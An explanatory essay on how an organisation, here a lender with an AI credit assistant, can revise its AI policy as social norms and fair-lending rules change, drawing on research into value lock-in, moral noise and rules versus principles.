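Public norms can change without a vote or a published notice. Suppose the lender's assistant ranks applicants lower if they have gaps in their employment. Over several years, more people come to think it unfair to count time spent caring for a sick parent against an applicant. The lender may first learn of this change from complaints.

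### Google DeepMind's model of changing norms

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of what happens when people rely on personal AI assistants while norms change. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their model represents values as positions in a space and follows three of them:

- $V$, the values a user holds
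- $M$, the assistant's picture of those values
- $E$, the values that would suit the user's social environment best

The environment moves steadily or in sudden jumps. At each step, the assistant updates its picture of the user:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the assistant closes 5% of the gap between its picture and the user's current values. The user's values change as well:

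$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w_{\text{learn}}(E_t - V_t) + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w_{\text{soc}}(\bar{V}_t - V_t) + \text{noise}$$

The first pull comes from experience of the environment. The second comes from the assistant, which draws the user back towards the values it has learned, with strength $\alpha$. The third comes from the user's social contacts, whose average values are $\bar{V}$. The noise represents the user's own exploration.

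If all users are identical, the social pull is zero. Leave out the noise as well, and let the environment move a distance $v$ at every step. After a while, $V$ and $M$ also move by $v$ per step, each some way behind. For the assistant's picture to move that fast, its update must equal $v$:

$$\lambda(V - M) = v \quad\Rightarrow\quad V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The same must hold for the user:

$$w_{\text{learn}}(E - V) - \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lambda} = v \quad\Rightarrow\quad E - V = \frac{v}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

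This agrees with the lag of $(\alpha + \lambda)\,v / (\lambda\, w_{\text{learn}})$ that Tomašev and colleagues derive. With $v = 0.01$, $w_{\text{learn}} = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a user without AI influence ($\alpha = 0$) stays 0.1 behind the environment, or 10 steps. AI influence of $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the lag to 0.5, or 50 steps. An assistant that learned four times as fast ($\lambda = 0.2$) would reduce it to 0.2.

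Users in the model are unlikely to notice the problem. They use an assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate, but the gap between the picture and the user is $v/\lambda$, or 0.2, no matter how strongly the assistant influences them. With a gap of 0.2, people still use the assistant 82% of the time at the paper's default settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They also consider institutions that follow public opinion. When people's views change more slowly, these institutions change more slowly too, which leaves people less to catch up with. If institutions close 5% of the gap to public opinion at each step, their formula puts the pace of change at 67% of what outside forces alone would produce. With the assistant's influence at 0.2, the pace falls to 29%.

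Unlike a personal assistant, the lender's assistant follows a company policy instead of learning each loan officer's values. One extension of the model is closer to this case because it adds a fixed set of developer-defined values that also pulls on $M$. Tomašev and colleagues solve it only for an unchanging environment. If the environment keeps moving, the same equations give a lag that grows for as long as the policy stays fixed. With the numbers above, and a policy that pulls on $M$ as strongly as the user does, users' values would move at half the speed of the environment.

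These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure real people. The model assumes that everyone has an assistant, that values change by simple linear rules, and that people are better off the closer they are to their environment. The last assumption means an assistant that pulls people towards their past has to do harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish good changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and that holding on to older values could protect people when a change is harmful.

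### Value lock-in

The main argument for revising a model regularly is the risk of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives fade. A lender's assistant trained on the attitudes of 1970 would have learned to doubt a married woman's application, and the more decisions it influenced, the more normal those doubts would have seemed.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how this could happen through feedback. A language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, the users take the answers as independent evidence, and the next version learns from the more confident users. In their mathematical version, $n$ users give the model's belief a weight $b$ relative to their own, and the model gives each user's belief a weight $a$. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

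$$n\,a\,b > 1$$

With 100 users, the formula predicts lock-in when both weights are even slightly above 0.1. It leaves out fact-checking and anything the model learns from other sources, both of which would work against lock-in.

Evidence from real conversations is mixed. The researchers examined a year of chats by about 167,000 people and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, which fits the hypothesis. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says the long-run consequences are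 unknown and suggests that a diversity of models and deliberate cross-checking may weaken the loop.

If loan officers usually accept the assistant's ranking and the lender trains the next version on accepted rankings, the lender is mostly training the assistant on the assistant's own output. Officers could rank some files without seeing the assistant's ranking, which would give the lender a record of human judgement to compare with the assistant's.

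### Training on nine centuries of text

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models on moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and newspapers. They trained two versions of Llama 3 on each century's text, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They then used a questionnaire to score each model's values on 19 scales.

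The project sets three tasks. In the first, an AI system receives the preferences of one century after another and has to keep up with them. In the second, it has to get close to the values of later centuries before seeing them. In the third, the system also influences the simulated people, and the score depends on whether they still develop as people did in history.

The simplest method retrains the model on each century's preferences as they arrive. An extrapolating method trains it on a forecast of future preferences. For example, if support for an answer rose from 40% to 50% between two centuries, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 60%. The table shows results for training with direct preference optimisation. Higher scores are better, and each column has its own scale.

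| Method | Keeping up | Predicting | Influencing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining each century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order forecast | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order forecast | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting did worse than simple retraining even at prediction, and helped only in the third task. With reinforcement learning from human feedback instead, the second-order forecast did best on the first two tasks. The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. The historical models also reflected past values only weakly, which is unsurprising because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. Nearly all the documents were in English.

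A deeper problem with the scoring is that the second and third tasks give more credit for resembling later centuries, even though the researchers wanted to avoid assuming which way progress runs. That works for the abolition of slavery, but it would also reward a system for anticipating a later century's mistakes. A lender couldn't use a forecast of future opinion to justify a policy, because an applicant it turned down could fairly ask why that forecast should decide a loan today.

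Later research has focused more on how values and AI systems affect each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* shares its lead author with *ProgressGym*, and the Google DeepMind model uses simpler mathematics to describe a similar loop. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes how Klassen and colleagues judge a system by how well it satisfies different parties over time, instead of one answer at a time.

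### Fashion, pressure and profit

A lender that revises its policy too readily may mistake noise in people's answers for moral change. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the questions came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

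Suppose the lender asks 300 past applicants whether it should ignore career breaks, and 60% agree. If it asks them again and a random 10% switch sides, the share who agree would usually be between 55% and 61%. A result of 56% would be little evidence that views had shifted, but 75% would be hard to explain by chance.

Even a consistent change in people's choices needs an explanation. Some participants gradually based their choices on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show whether these participants had worked out what mattered to them or were tired, so the lender should also ask people for their reasons. The study lasted only days and used imaginary decisions by people without medical training, so it can't show how fast real norms change.

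Pressure can also produce a change that doesn't last. The disparate-impact rule followed a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. The agency received about 64,500 comments, and Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that most commenters opposed the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that two organisations had sued on 29 October to overturn it. A lender that retrained its assistant in July to rank by length of residence might have to undo the work if the suit succeeds.

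Keeping the stricter standard may not resolve a conflict between laws, even though it seems safer. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, and *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If the courts agree, a lender in New Jersey couldn't comply with both state and federal law by following the stricter rule.

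A profit motive is harder to spot because the lender can present a profitable change as progress. Its sales team might argue that customers now expect quick decisions and no longer want to hear about cheaper loans. This could be true, but the lender would earn more if everyone believed it, so it should ask for better evidence than it would for a change that cost it money.

### Precise rules or room for judgement

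If a policy needs fewer revisions, people have fewer opportunities to change it to suit fashion or profit. A principle such as "do not disadvantage applicants because of their origin" can cover surnames, birthplaces and kinds of data that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a lender that only bans the use of ZIP codes has to amend its rule when the assistant starts to use phone prefixes instead. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect judgement to cope better with change than rules do, citing a passage from Anthropic's constitution for Claude that contrasts predictable, easily checked rules with judgement that can adapt to new situations.

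Rules are much easier to audit than principles. A tester can change the ZIP code in 1,000 otherwise identical files and count how often the ranking changes. An auditor testing the principle first has to decide whether length of residence is a fair measure of stability or a disguised measure of origin, and two careful auditors may disagree.

The meaning of a principle can also change while its wording stays the same. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has forbidden discrimination by national origin since 1976. Regulators interpreted the Act to cover disparate impact in 1977 and reversed that interpretation in 2026. They made both changes publicly. But if the lender trains its assistant on a principle and later changes the base model, the new model may interpret "disadvantage" differently without anyone deciding that it should. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, since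 it found that post-training shifted the values of different models in different directions.

The lender can combine the two by giving the assistant a principle and a dated list of decided cases. For example, the list might allow the assistant to point out a missing birthplace on a form but forbid it to rank by length of residence. The cases show how the lender currently interprets the principle, and the lender can also use them to test each new base model. US bank regulators have also moved towards principles in their revised guidance on managing models, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*. This gives banks more freedom, but without a fixed rule to cite, they need better records of the reasons for their choices.

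### How to make a defensible revision

A defensible revision needs a trigger, stated reasons, a named decision-maker and a way to reverse it. The table shows how these four requirements apply to the lender's three US examples.

| | Federal rule on disparate impact | New edition of the advisers' code | Changed views on career breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule's publication | The new edition's publication | Two surveys, six months apart, with the same result |
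| Reasons to record | What the lender must do, what it now may do, and what each state requires | Why the lender accepts or rejects the new duty | Survey results, people's explanations and repayment records |
| Decision-maker | Head of compliance | Head of lending, if compliance agrees | The board's credit committee |
| Way back | Reconsider if a court overturns the rule | Review after a year | Restore the old ranking if missed payments pass a set limit |

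As with its safety tests, the lender should choose the trigger before it sees the evidence, so it can't keep running surveys until one supports the change it wants. The trigger should only start a review, because the credit committee may find that opinion has changed and still decide not to follow it.

The reasons for a change should include who gains, who loses, how much the lender expects to earn, and what evidence would have led to a different decision. It makes sense to require more evidence for removing a protection than for adding one, because the applicants who would lose it usually have no part in the decision.

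A person or committee should decide when norms have changed. Applicants and regulators should be able to question them, and their pay shouldn't depend on the number of loans sold. A language model can summarise complaints or draft new examples, but if the lender also lets it decide when norms have changed, this creates a feedback loop that could lead to lock-in.

The lender keeps the old policy, weights and tests so that it can undo a change. The tests also need a date, because they become outdated just as the policy does. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that in five well-known tests of factual knowledge, between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions no longer matched the facts.

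Restoring the old version of the policy doesn't help people the lender turned down under the new one. The lender should therefore record which version applied to each application. If it reverses the change, it can then find the affected applicants, have a person review their files again and offer them a new decision.
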